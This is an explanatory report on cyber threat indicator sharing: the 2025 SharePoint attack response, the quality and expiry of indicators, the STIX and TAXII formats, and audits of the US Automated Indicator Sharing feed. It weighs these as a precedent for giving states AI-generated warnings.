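# Cyber threat indicator sharing as a precedent for giving states AI-generated warnings without the AI

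## What it means to share security outputs without the tools

In cyber threat information sharing, companies, governments and volunteer groups pass one another the signs of computer attacks, so that an attack on one organisation helps others protect themselves. Most of what they exchange is short and technical, such as the internet address an attacker used, the fingerprint of a malicious file, or a pattern for a security tool to search for. Some of it is emailed between people who know each other, and some passes between machines without anyone reading it first.

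The recipient gets the results of someone else's detection work but not the tools that produced them. A government can block an address it is sent without having the sensors, analysts or software that found it. This interests people who work on AI governance because advanced AI systems have begun to do some of the detecting, and one proposal would share their findings with states that agree not to build such systems. Existing sharing of warnings from ordinary tools is the closest available evidence on whether that offer would be worth much to those states.

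### One attack, from first sighting to block

In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents inside an organisation. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) describes how the security company noticed. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks.) On the evening of 18 July, monitoring software on one customer's SharePoint server flagged a suspicious chain of programs. The analysts first assumed that someone had stolen a password. But the logs held no sign of a login, and they listed SharePoint's sign-out page as the source of the odd request. The attacker was exploiting a pair of flaws that let an outsider run commands without logging in, a technique that other researchers had demonstrated days earlier under the name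 ToolShell. The attacker had also left behind a small web page that did nothing but give out the server's secret cryptographic keys. Anyone holding those keys could return even after the owner had installed Microsoft's fix.

The investigation turned up several things that another defender could look for: the address the request came from, the name of the planted file, and the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents that serves as a fingerprint. Each of these is an indicator. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines indicators as technical artefacts or observables which suggest that an attack is imminent or under way, or that a compromise may already have happened. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026)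 quotes almost the same wording from the US government's own feed. An indicator is only a ground for suspicion, because a computer that contacts a listed address may have an innocent reason.

Other companies soon published indicators and detection rules. The antivirus company ESET listed the planted file's name and hash, and an attacking address first seen on 17 July. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, released a detection rule for Snort, a program that inspects network traffic. A detection rule, or signature, is a machine-readable pattern that a security tool matches against files, logs or traffic. It can be as simple as one indicator, but it can also describe behaviour. For the same campaign, a team at Splunk, which makes software for searching logs, wrote rules that look for suspicious requests to the vulnerable SharePoint page and for unusual programs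 started by SharePoint's processes.

Eye Security meanwhile scanned more than 23,000 SharePoint servers across the internet and found that attackers had compromised more than 400. The scan needed some care. SharePoint reports success even when a visitor asks for a page that does not exist, so the team had to check the length of each reply to tell a server that was leaking its keys from one that was merely polite. A finding of this sort concerns one particular server, and it calls for an alert: a message telling a particular recipient that something on its systems looks attacked or exposed. Eye Security's alerts gave the exact web address of the affected page. (Security staff also use "alert" for the notice that a tool shows its own operator when a rule matches; "alarm" is the clearer word for that.)

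Many of these messages went to national response teams, often called CERTs or CSIRTs, which handle computer security incidents for a country. A national team can often work out who runs a server, and the owner will take its phone call more seriously than an email from an unfamiliar foreign company. DIVD's *Sharepoint Mass-Exploitation (ToolShell) through CVE-2025-53770* (2025), the case file of a Dutch group of volunteer researchers, shows that the group also looked for planted files from 19 July and notified owners directly or through trusted third parties.

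The last step takes place on a network that the attackers have not yet entered. Suppose a hospital in another country runs its own SharePoint server, and its firewall uses a feed containing the attackers' addresses. When a request arrives from one of those addresses, the firewall drops it. Nobody at the hospital needs to understand the flaw or own the software that raised the first alarm. Unit 42, the research arm of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, describes roughly this step for the company's own products, which flag the known addresses as malicious. The mechanism is real enough, but this is a vendor's account and is not evidence of how many intrusions the products stopped.

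The early warnings also contained a mistake. Eye Security at first described the flaws as previously unknown, but on 29 July it corrected itself, saying the attackers seemed to have used flaws that Microsoft had patched on 8 July. DIVD's file, last edited in February 2026, still names a different flaw and lists no available patch. An administrator who believes that no patch exists will take the server offline instead of installing the July patch and changing the keys.

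### Outputs, access, or the model itself

A government or company with a strong defensive AI system could help another state in three ways. It could share only the system's outputs, which include indicators, rules, alerts and vulnerability reports. It could offer hosted access, letting the recipient send queries to a model that the provider runs and controls, and the provider could monitor this access or cut it off. Or it could give the recipient a model to run on its own computers, but then it could not reliably take the model back or see how the recipient uses it.

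Sharing outputs instead of the tool reduces the risk of misuse, because a tool that finds flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for intruders. A list of hostile addresses gives its holder almost no means of attacking anyone. Vulnerability reports are riskier to share, since they describe weaknesses that many organisations may not yet have repaired, and Eye Security withheld some details of its own findings while victims were still recovering. But a recipient that gets only the outputs depends on the provider. It learns only about the threats that the provider looked for and chose to pass on, and it cannot point the system at its own networks.

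The preference for sharing outputs fits a bargain that some proposals offer states, in which a state agrees not to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and receives benefits in return. The state gives up a possible source of economic and military strength, and the other parties face fewer developers of dangerous systems. Protection against cyberattack is a natural benefit to offer, because the state still faces attackers who may have advanced AI and has given up one way of building defenses against them. If outputs are enough to protect the state, the provider can keep its promise without spreading the capability that the agreement restricts. Otherwise, the state has accepted a poor substitute for what it gave up and has reason to leave the agreement.

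### Four tests

Johnson and colleagues say that a good indicator is timely, relevant, accurate, specific and actionable. Four tests largely overlap with these criteria and are easier to apply to a whole sharing scheme: quality, latency, volume and the recipient's ability to act.

Quality depends on precision, the share of indicators or alarms that are truly malicious, and coverage, the share of real threats that a source lists. A list of one verified hostile address has perfect precision but almost no coverage. Attempts to improve one often reduce the other. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules in security operations centres, found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which practitioners believe widen coverage, significantly increased analysts' unnecessary work. So did rules that fail to separate successful attacks from unsuccessful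 ones.

Latency is the delay between a threat's first appearance and the moment a recipient can use the warning. It depends heavily on which event counts as the first appearance. By its own account, Eye Security got its first alarm on 18 July and found its first dozens of victims within hours of the scan, which is fast. But it also reports that Microsoft had observed attacks on 7 July, and *Active exploitation of on-premise SharePoint Server vulnerabilities “ToolShell”* (2025), by the security company WithSecure, records an attempt on 14 July. For a hospital that first heard of the campaign through Eye Security, the latency was at least eleven days.

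Volume is the amount of material that arrives relative to what the recipient can process. Johnson and colleagues warn that frequent, large exchanges can overwhelm an organisation, and suggest that organisations not yet able to handle automated feeds begin with summaries and manual exchange. A feed can be too large to use even if every item in it is correct, because irrelevant items take time to sort.

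Ability to act means having the staff, tools, authority and contacts to turn a warning into a block or a fix. Johnson and colleagues write that outside information has value only as far as the recipient can act on it, and that sharing adds to an organisation's basic security without replacing it. Secrecy can also be an obstacle, since staff without a clearance can make little use of a classified warning. Paine (2023) is more hopeful in *Indicators of Compromise*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. A small manufacturer with only basic security can still deploy indicators at low cost, and a filtering service that refuses to look up hostile domain names can protect organisations that never receive an indicator. Both views seem right, but about different tasks. A firewall drops a listed address automatically, but in the SharePoint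 case somebody also had to install the patch, change the keys, restart the service and check for intruders who were already inside.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Precision depends on both the rule and the base rate, which is the proportion of attacks among the events the rule examines.

Take a network with a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. A detection rule catches nine of the ten, and it misfires on one benign event in a thousand. Both figures sound good. The day's results look like this:

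| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign events | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The recipient gets nine true alarms among about a thousand false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take some 168 hours of work a day, or twenty-one people on eight-hour shifts. A rule that caught all ten attacks would add only one true alarm to the same thousand false ones, so the misfires have to fall. For half the alarms to be real, the rule could misfire on only about one benign event in 111,000.

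In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considers a small installation that produces a million log records a day, twenty of which come from two intrusions. If a detector flagged all twenty and misfired on about one benign record in 100,000, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it misfired on one in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be. Axelsson doubted that people would still heed the alarms at that point. Studies of operators in industrial plants suggested to him that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security.

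His numbers were assumptions, but newer ones come from practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites one large operational environment where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alarms, or one in ten thousand, were linked to true attacks. This is far worse than the worked example, but it comes from a single site. The figure appears to originate in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), and as that title suggests, the other alarms are not all errors. A rule may match exactly what its writer intended and still take up an analyst's time with an attack that failed, or with an outdated program that the organisation already knows about and has decided to accept.

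This arithmetic means that a rule's good precision at home does not guarantee good precision abroad. If the receiving network had one malicious event a day instead of ten, the same rule would produce roughly one true alarm for every thousand false ones. The recipient's ordinary traffic will also differ, which will change the rate of false alarms. The provider cannot work out the recipient's rate of malicious events or false alarms from its own data.

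### Why indicators expire

The base-rate problem barely affects some indicators. A hash matches one exact file, and Paine puts its false positives at effectively nil. But an attacker can defeat it by recompiling the program or changing a trivial part of the file, which produces a new hash.

Defenders describe this trade-off with the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Hashes are at the bottom. Internet addresses come next, followed by domain names, and an attacker can replace these by finding a new provider or registering a new name. Traces such as the timing of malicious software's contact with its controller are harder to alter, and attack tools are harder still. The attacker's methods are at the top because changing them can mean devising a new attack. Indicators higher in the pyramid are also harder for defenders to use. Methods take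 intensive research to identify, rules that describe them are more likely to flag innocent activity, and the staff who use such rules need better training. Paine notes that exactly how the attacker's pain relates to an indicator's fragility and precision still needs research.

The SharePoint campaign shows how lower-level indicators fail. Eye Security traced the successful wave of 18 July to one address and the next morning's wave to another, so blocking the first address did nothing against the second wave. The planted file was no more reliable, since it was only one variant and the attack could run entirely in the server's memory. The request itself changed less. WithSecure saw the same request pattern, with the same false origin, arrive from different addresses, so a rule describing the request would have matched it regardless of address.

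Indicators also expire for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's skill. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* that owners clean up infected machines and internet providers reassign addresses, so a block that once stopped an attacker may later cut off a legitimate customer. Cloud services add to this risk because many unrelated users can share one address at the same time. Blocking also shortens an indicator's useful life. As more members of a sharing community block an address, the attack stops working and the attacker moves elsewhere, which is why some communities lower an indicator's score as it ages.

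Short-lived indicators are still useful because attackers do not always change their addresses, and a defender who ignores a known address because it might soon go stale may miss an easy chance to stop them. Paine reports from experience of protecting public-sector bodies that indicators for Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals also use, disrupt real attacks if someone refreshes them regularly, though the report gives no figures. Refreshing includes removing old indicators, because a provider that sends only additions leaves its recipients blocking a growing number of addresses that now belong to somebody else.

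## STIX and TAXII, the common format and delivery protocol

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a language for describing cyber threats in a form that computers can read. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for sending these descriptions between organisations' systems. Many security products support both, and the US government's indicator feed uses them, so a state that received AI-generated warnings would probably get some of the warnings in this form.

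### From web pages to a shared format

Security companies described the SharePoint attacks on web pages written for people. To use them all, a defender had to read each page, copy out the addresses and hashes, remove the repeats and enter the rest into a security tool. This is slow work. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites a project in which three full-time annotators needed five months to label 133 threat reports. Machine-readable lists were quicker to use, but each producer had its own layout, so a recipient needed separate software to read each one.

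The US Department of Homeland Security and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for US government agencies, designed STIX as a shared format. MITRE introduced the first version in 2012. It used XML, a text format that wraps each piece of data in named tags, and placed objects inside other objects, which made the files hard for programs to read. Two producers could also structure the same threat data differently. For example, one source put a hostile address inside the indicator, while another stored it separately and referred to it by an identifier.

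The department later contributed the specifications to OASIS, a consortium that publishes open technical standards (OASIS 2021). OASIS published STIX 2 in 2017. It replaced XML with JSON, a lighter text format of names and values, and the nesting with a flat set of objects that refer to one another by identifier. Version 2.1 and a matching version of TAXII became OASIS Standards on 10 June 2021. A later draft, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), corrects mistakes in the text and adds some vocabulary terms but keeps the design.

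Jin and colleagues found that many providers still published STIX 1 long after the redesigned STIX 2 appeared. A single TAXII server cannot share both versions, and a recipient that wanted all the shared data had to run software for both.

### One indicator, field by field

The following STIX 2.1 indicator is invented. It describes an IP address like those used to attack SharePoint servers in July 2025, but the address comes from a range reserved for documentation.

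```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f1c9a52-7b0e-4d6a-9c41-5e8f2a7d6b10",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--a7d2f5c8-1e34-4b9f-8d60-2c5b7e9f1a03",
  "created": "2025-07-19T08:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2025-07-19T08:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Address attacking SharePoint servers",
  "indicator_types": ["malicious-activity"],
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '198.51.100.24']",
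  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2025-07-18T18:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2025-08-01T00:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 80
}
```

The first two fields give the kind of object and the version of STIX. The `id` is unique, so a recipient that gets the same object from two places can discard one copy. The optional `created_by_ref` field points to another object that describes the producer. A producer can leave it out to stay anonymous.

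`created` and `modified` hold the same time in a new object. If the producer later corrects the indicator, it keeps the `id` and the `created` time and moves `modified` forward, and recipients treat the latest version as the current one. Only the original producer may do this. Anyone else must publish a new object with a new `id`, preferably linked to the original. The producer can also permanently withdraw an indicator by adding a `revoked` field. But OASIS leaves open what the recipient's software should do with a revoked object, so a firewall may keep blocking an address that the producer has cleared.

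The `name` is for people, and `indicator_types` helps with sorting. A security tool matches the `pattern` against its own data. Here the pattern matches any record that contains the address 198.51.100.24, whether the traffic was going to or from it. Longer patterns can combine several conditions or require events to occur within a set time. OASIS wrote its own pattern language after reviewing existing ones, including those of Snort and the file-matching tool YARA. It concluded that none covered what STIX needed and that extending one would raise technical and licensing problems. Producers can still send a Snort or YARA rule in the `pattern` field if they name the language in `pattern_type`.

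The two validity dates are meant to keep recipients from acting on outdated indicators. Every indicator must have a `valid_from` date, but `valid_until` is optional, and without it the recipient has to guess when to stop blocking.

`confidence` is a number from 0 to 100 for how sure the producer is that the information is correct. The format doesn't require this number to be based on a track record, so a producer can write 80 without having checked how many of the indicators it previously rated 80 turned out to be malicious. A missing value means the producer has not stated its confidence, which is different from a value of zero.

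### What else the format can carry

Indicators are one of eighteen main kinds of object in STIX 2.1. Others describe attackers, campaigns, malware, attack methods, vulnerabilities and the fixes for them, which STIX calls courses of action. Separate relationship objects connect these, recording for example that an indicator "indicates" a piece of malware or that a course of action "remediates" a vulnerability.

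In the SharePoint case, a producer could have linked the hostile address to the planted web page, the page to the flaws that let the attackers in, and the flaws to the advice to install the patch and change the server's keys. A hospital that found the address in its logs could then have followed the links and learned that blocking the address was not enough. A person would still have had to read the advice, because a course of action in STIX 2.1 contains prose, not machine-executable instructions.

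Recipients can report back with a sighting, an object that records that someone saw a listed threat and how many times. A producer that receives sightings learns which of its indicators appear on real networks.

STIX also suggests standard terms for many fields, so that one producer does not write "Energy" where another writes "Energy Sector". But producers may use other words, and recipients may ignore words they do not recognise. OASIS acknowledges in a guide to good practice that there are often several equally good ways to express the same thing. Tools work together reliably only if all producers choose the same one.

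### Delivery through TAXII

OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) describes two ways to deliver information. In a collection, a producer stores objects on a server and recipients request them. In a channel, producers push objects to many recipients, and each recipient can receive objects from many producers. Version 2.1 defines only collections; it reserves the names needed for channels and leaves the rest to a later version.

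A typical exchange runs over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that web browsers use. The recipient's software logs in to the server, gets a list of the collections it may read, and requests the objects added since its last visit. If there are many, the server returns them in batches. An operator can set up a group of collections for a particular circle of trusted members. The two standards can be used separately, since TAXII can carry other formats and a producer can send STIX objects by email.

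Recipients have to request new indicators, so each one stays on the server until the next request. If the recipient's software checks every hour, this adds half an hour on average, which is short compared with the delay of eleven days or more in the SharePoint case. Most of the delay in a sharing scheme comes before the producer writes the indicator or after the recipient's software fetches it, so a faster protocol would save little time.

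### What producers put into it

Jin and colleagues collected STIX objects from public sources to see how people use the format. Of the 84 STIX-related services they started with, 23 were inaccessible, 19 were closed to outsiders or charged money, and 32 used STIX in their products without publishing any. The remaining ten were seven TAXII servers and three online repositories. Between 31 October 2014 and 10 April 2023, these sources shared about 10.4 million objects, of which about 6.4 million were unique.

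That comes to 2,063 unique objects a day. The AV-TEST Institute, a German laboratory that tests antivirus products, registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, so the public sources would have covered less than 0.5 per cent of them even if every object had described a different new program. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because sharing grew over the period and one good rule can catch thousands of related files, but it does show why lists of hashes cannot keep up. Jin and colleagues mention Cerber, a family of ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) that at one time produced a new variant every fifteen seconds. At that rate it would produce 5,760 new files a day, more than twice the daily output of all ten sources.

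About 38 per cent of the objects duplicated another object from the same source, and in the STIX 1 data from the server Hail a TAXII the share was about half. Only 4 per cent duplicated an object from a different source. This low overlap matters more than the duplicates, which are easy to remove, because a recipient that relies on one source misses nearly everything in the other nine. That recipient also stops receiving new data if its source stops sharing. Hail a TAXII, which supplied more than half of all the STIX 1 objects, appears to have stopped sharing in June 2022.

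The researchers compared the date of each indicator with the date the same item first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files and web addresses through dozens of security engines. About 72 per cent of web addresses (URLs) appeared in STIX on the same day or earlier. File hashes appeared in STIX much later than on VirusTotal. Some delay is expected, since analysts often upload a suspicious file to VirusTotal to find out what it is. The delay still matters because, by one estimate the researchers cite, 54 per cent of malware samples are active for only 24 hours.

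Two sources listed the hash of an initial sample of Mirai, software that took over internet-connected devices, and they did so 43 and 55 days after the file reached VirusTotal. For WannaCry, a ransomware worm, the delays were 96 and 109 days. Later variants took 10 to 50 days on average. These delays are counted from the first upload, which can be well before anyone understands what the file is, so some of the delay reflects slow recognition rather than slow sharing.

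Jin and colleagues also conclude that producers share STIX data within two to four days of a security incident, but the evidence for this is weaker. They tested whether a rise in reported incidents predicted a later rise in STIX objects. They found a link at two to four days for one source of incident reports and at two to twelve days for security news sites, but none for newly published software vulnerabilities. The test does not establish that the new STIX objects concerned those incidents.

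Indicators made up 99 per cent of the STIX 1 objects and 95 per cent of the STIX 2 objects. File hashes and URLs account for more than 90 per cent of the data according to the paper's summary, but about 70 per cent in its breakdown for 2020 and 2021, where domain names make up most of the rest. On either count, producers mostly sent simple lists, although STIX can describe whole campaigns.

Only 0.09 per cent of the STIX 1 indicators, 3,482 of 3.8 million, came with a detection rule, such as one for Snort. The paper's summary gives this percentage without saying that it covers STIX 1 alone. Every STIX 2 indicator has a pattern, because the format requires one, but a pattern may match only a single hash. The paper does not report how many STIX 2 patterns do more than this.

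The optional fields that would help a recipient most were usually empty. Only 1.4 per cent of STIX 2 indicators had a `valid_until` date. Jin and colleagues list eighteen fields used in STIX 2 indicators, and `confidence` is not among them, so apparently none of the 2.3 million indicators had a confidence value, whereas about a third did in the older format. A firewall that imported the STIX 2 data would therefore have lacked an expiry date for almost every address, and it could not have blocked only the entries that the producer was confident about.

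**Accuracy.** The researchers looked up 672,985 items from 2020 and 2021 on VirusTotal. At least one engine flagged 78 per cent of them, but the result depended heavily on the kind of item:

| Kind of item | Number checked | At least one engine flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| URL | 377,857 | 97% |
| Domain name | 163,121 | 40% |
| File hash | 88,470 | 78% |
| Internet address | 43,537 | 51% |

Most of the hashes that fell short were for files VirusTotal had no record of. Engines flagged 98 per cent of the hashes it did have on record. The domain and internet address entries may have been correct despite their low figures, because the engines may have missed them or attackers may have abandoned them before the researchers checked.

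The excellent result for URLs comes largely from PhishTank, a site where volunteers report fraudulent web pages. It supplied nearly nine in ten of the URLs, and engines flagged 99.8 per cent of its entries, compared with 78 per cent of URLs with no named producer. The speed test covered almost the same number of URLs, so PhishTank probably accounts for much of that result too. If any of the engines use PhishTank's list, the high score also comes partly from checking the list against itself. Producers do not have to identify themselves, and only about half of the STIX 1 indicators and a tenth of the STIX 2 ones named a producer.

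In 19 per cent of the entries for attackers, the name belonged to a piece of malware or a method of attack. This is a filing mistake and does not mean that producers blamed the wrong group for that share of attacks. There were also only about 1,400 of these entries across both versions. Malware names were even less consistent. About 60 per cent matched nothing in three widely used reference lists, mostly because producers used names of their own, though some were misspellings, such as "Wancry".

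A more demanding test checked the links between indicators and other objects against 4,042 reports by security companies. In STIX 1, 90 per cent of the links to attackers agreed with the reports. In STIX 2, 46 per cent of the links to attackers and 5 per cent of the links to malware agreed. These figures probably overstate the errors, because the naming problems would make many correct links look wrong, but an analyst searching by malware name would face the same mismatch.

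### How far the findings reach

The study's largest limit is that Jin and colleagues sampled only sources that anyone can download for free, leaving out the 19 services that were closed or charged for access. Those services may be better, since members who know one another have a reputation to protect and paying customers can complain, or they may have the same problems. Jin and colleagues also did not track what recipients did with the data.

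An independent standard of what is malicious is also hard to find. The three scanning services the researchers used disagreed widely. Engines on VirusTotal flagged 78 per cent of the items and those on MetaDefender 68 per cent, while HybridAnalysis confirmed only 10 per cent. *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Ali, Hwang and Lin, 2025) reports the same problem with 600 indicators taken from published threat reports and looked up in February 2025. VirusTotal classed 84 per cent as malicious and AlienVault, a platform where users share threat information, classed 74 per cent. The paper gives 0.02 per cent for MetaDefender, which must be an error, since one indicator out of 600 is 0.17 per cent.

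Ali and colleagues also compared the platforms' answers with the STIX 2.1 objects that they considered useful to a recipient. On average, AlienVault's answers covered about 30 per cent of these objects. VirusTotal's covered 4 per cent, and only for internet addresses, and MetaDefender's covered none. The researchers used each platform's own query service, so these figures don't measure how much STIX the platforms publish elsewhere, but a recipient who relies on such lookups still has to translate most of what comes back. AlienVault's records for internet addresses had also gone about 219 days, on average, since their last update.

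### What a shared format can fix

STIX solved the problem of reading other people's data. Jin and colleagues loaded more than ten million objects from ten sources into one database, which they could hardly have done with web pages. They still had to convert the STIX 1 files to JSON and reconcile the different ways producers attached addresses to indicators.

Many of the remaining faults come from producers' habits, so a producer could correct them in its own output. A provider that sent AI-generated warnings to states could include an expiry date and a confidence value every time, and sign its work. Before release, it could run a program that rejects duplicates and catches errors such as an attacker's name in the malware field. Jin and colleagues recommend automated checks of this kind, along with training and a public record of each producer's accuracy. They also propose a public register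 of malware names, like the CVE catalogue, which numbers known software vulnerabilities, but one provider cannot create that alone.

STIX does not ensure that a warning is early or correct. A hash that arrives a month after the malware appeared is no more useful in STIX than in an email, and a wrong address in a valid STIX object will pass every format check and go straight to the firewall. Automation can make such an error more harmful, because nobody reads the entry before the block takes effect.

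The format also cannot make recipients report back. Jin and colleagues found sightings attached to 116 of the 3.8 million STIX 1 indicators, and 1,273 sighting objects alongside 2.3 million STIX 2 indicators. Some recipients may have done so by other means, but the public STIX data gave producers almost no evidence of whether anyone had encountered the threats they listed.

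## Automated Indicator Sharing, the US government's feed

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free service through which the US government collects indicators from agencies, companies and foreign partners and passes them on in STIX, a machine-readable format. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started it in March 2016, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a DHS agency created in 2018, now runs it. Foreign governments can already sign up for the feed, so its record bears directly on how useful such warnings are to them.

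AIS is also unusually well documented. The law behind it requires inspectors general, who audit US departments and report to Congress, to review the sharing every two years. The DHS inspector general has published five audits covering 2015 to 2024.

### What Congress set up

Before 2015, organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information, according to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a 2025 review by Congress's auditors. Companies also had legal reasons not to share, since handing over logs might expose customers' personal details and exchanging information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns.

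The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act became law on 18 December 2015 and dealt with both problems. (Lawyers often call it CISA too, though it is older than the agency.) It told DHS to build a system that could receive threat information from outside the government and pass it to federal agencies. It left sharing voluntary and protected private companies from liability if they followed the official procedures. In return, anyone who shared had to remove personal information not directly related to a threat.

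Under the Act, a "cyber threat indicator" can be a hostile address, a software vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an attack has caused. A "defensive measure" is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, including a signature. So the law allows AIS to carry detection rules and vulnerability reports as well as lists of addresses. The auditors mostly count indicators and defensive measures together, and the totals below do the same.

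### From submission to delivery

Suppose a regional bank in the United States finds an address attacking its servers and wants to warn others through AIS.

The bank first has to join AIS. Almost any organisation can, including state and local governments, foreign governments and foreign companies, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). Federal agencies sign an agreement among themselves, and everyone else signs the AIS Terms of Use. Companies can sign a third agreement to join a smaller programme in which CISA's analysts review submissions and ask the sender for details. An organisation that does not want its own connection can get AIS data through an industry sharing centre or a commercial security product that includes it.

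The bank's software then writes the address as a STIX object and sends it to CISA over an encrypted connection. This step stops many would-be contributors. Smaller agencies and companies can email a report, but often lack the staff and tools to turn it into STIX, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). The bank can also attach a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how far recipients may share the information. AIS does not carry anything labelled red, the most restrictive colour.

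A program then scans the submission for anything that looks like personal information. If it finds nothing, the indicator moves on without review. Otherwise, a CISA analyst reads the submission and deletes anything not directly related to the threat. The analyst would keep an attacker's phishing address, for example, but would normally remove the name of the employee who received the email. CISA also hides the bank's identity from recipients unless the bank has agreed to share it with other agencies.

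The fourth step dates from AIS 2.0, which CISA released to early adopters in March 2022. CISA now attaches an "opinion score", its rating of whether other sources available to it corroborate the indicator. In the STIX `confidence` field, by contrast, the producer rates its own information. A recipient can set a threshold and have its software ignore anything that scores below it. The weakness is that few other sources will have seen a new attack. If the bank is the first to see an address, there may be nothing to corroborate it, and a recipient that filters strictly will discard the indicator when it would be most useful. An AI system that detected attacks before anyone else would face this problem constantly.

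Finally, CISA places the indicator in one or more TAXII collections, from which recipients' software retrieves it. The public collection is open to every participant, the federal collection only to agencies, and the third serves the smaller programme.

Some indicators come from classified government reports and take a slower route, in which analysts remove the secret parts and enter the rest into the unclassified system. The background often stays classified, so recipients get an address without learning why the government considers it hostile. CISA also used to send classified indicators to a few operators of critical infrastructure, and it sent 2,315 indicators this way in 2023. It stopped in 2024 because it judged that the likely successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff.

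### What foreign governments receive

In 2018 the participants included thirteen foreign computer emergency response teams. Foreign governments join under the same Terms of Use as private companies, so they can read the public collection but not the federal one.

In 2018 CISA shared about 4 million indicators with federal agencies and only 407,831 with everyone else, so a foreign response team could see about a tenth of what a US agency could. By 2024 the public and federal collections were nearly the same size, at 4.96 million and 5.32 million entries, because one large contributor had put its indicators into both.

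US agencies also withhold some material specifically from foreigners. Some told the inspector general's 2022 auditors that they were willing to share with American companies but worried about sharing abroad. In the 2025 audit, CISA officials reported that some agencies still preferred to share only within the federal government. A contributor to the public collection cannot choose which countries read it, so an agency that distrusts one participant has a reason to withhold an indicator from all of them. CISA's newer threat-sharing strategy lists international partners as a priority but does not change who reads the public collection.

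### More indicators, with little to explain them

The inspector general's yearly figures for AIS follow. The indicator totals are sums across collections, so an indicator that CISA placed in two collections counts twice.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | All participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | nearly 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
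| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

By these numbers the programme looked like a success until 2020, but auditors criticised it from the start. The first audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Biennial Report on DHS' Implementation of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2017), covered 2015 and 2016 and found that the department had put speed and volume ahead of quality. AIS shared data automatically through a fixed set of fields, which had little room for how an attacker worked or what a recipient should do. Some recipients could not tell whether an indicator required action or was only for information.

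One federal agency told the auditors that it had received 11,447 indicators in 2016 and found only two or three to be malicious and connected to an incident, or about one in 4,000 at best. The figure shows how little one recipient got from a year of the feed, but it may understate the feed's precision, because many of the other addresses may have been hostile without ever contacting that agency.

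Officials also told the same auditors that the indicators had helped the Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, to convict several criminals for attacks on US networks. But in the inspectors' joint review for 2023 and 2024, Justice Department officials said that they do not track such cases, and senior prosecutors could not recall one in which information shared under the Act had served as evidence in court. An indicator can still help investigators without being used as evidence.

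In 2017, the department accepted all five recommendations, including more help for participants and better tools for its analysts. One analyst had said that checking a single serious indicator could take up to an hour because he had to search several databases by hand.

The 2020 audit, which covered 2017 and 2018, found the same problem. Eleven of the seventeen participants interviewed said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do, and six had to add information from other sources. Four of the ten government agencies called the programme effective or helpful, compared with one of the seven companies, though seventeen interviews are a small sample.

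The auditors blamed the poor quality mainly on a shortage of contributors. Nearly all participants had joined to receive indicators, and only two of 188 sent any to CISA in 2017, and nine of 252 in 2018. CISA also had no full-time staff for the programme. Its manager had other duties, and the share of her time she spent on AIS fell from half in 2017 to a fifth in 2018. CISA accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations. It promised clearer instructions for contributors by the end of 2020, and said it could not finish AIS 2.0 until the standards body completed a document for testing whether STIX and TAXII products worked together.

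The third audit, published in August 2022, covered 2019 and 2020. CISA reported a 162 per cent rise in indicators in one year, but the auditors could not confirm it. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask contractors for the totals, because the agency had shut down its own reporting tool in 2018 for lack of staff. When the auditors tried to trace the count, CISA gave them two conflicting diagrams of how data moved through the archive. The table's figures for 2019 and 2020 are therefore CISA's own claims.

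Participants still complained about quality. The auditors interviewed three agencies and five other participants, who said that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. Some indicators were false positives, and private companies reported that the public feed had listed harmless addresses and files as threats. CISA improved its "allow list" of known good items so that AIS would stop sending them out. Larger recipients could filter out doubtful entries, but others had neither the expertise nor the software to do so.

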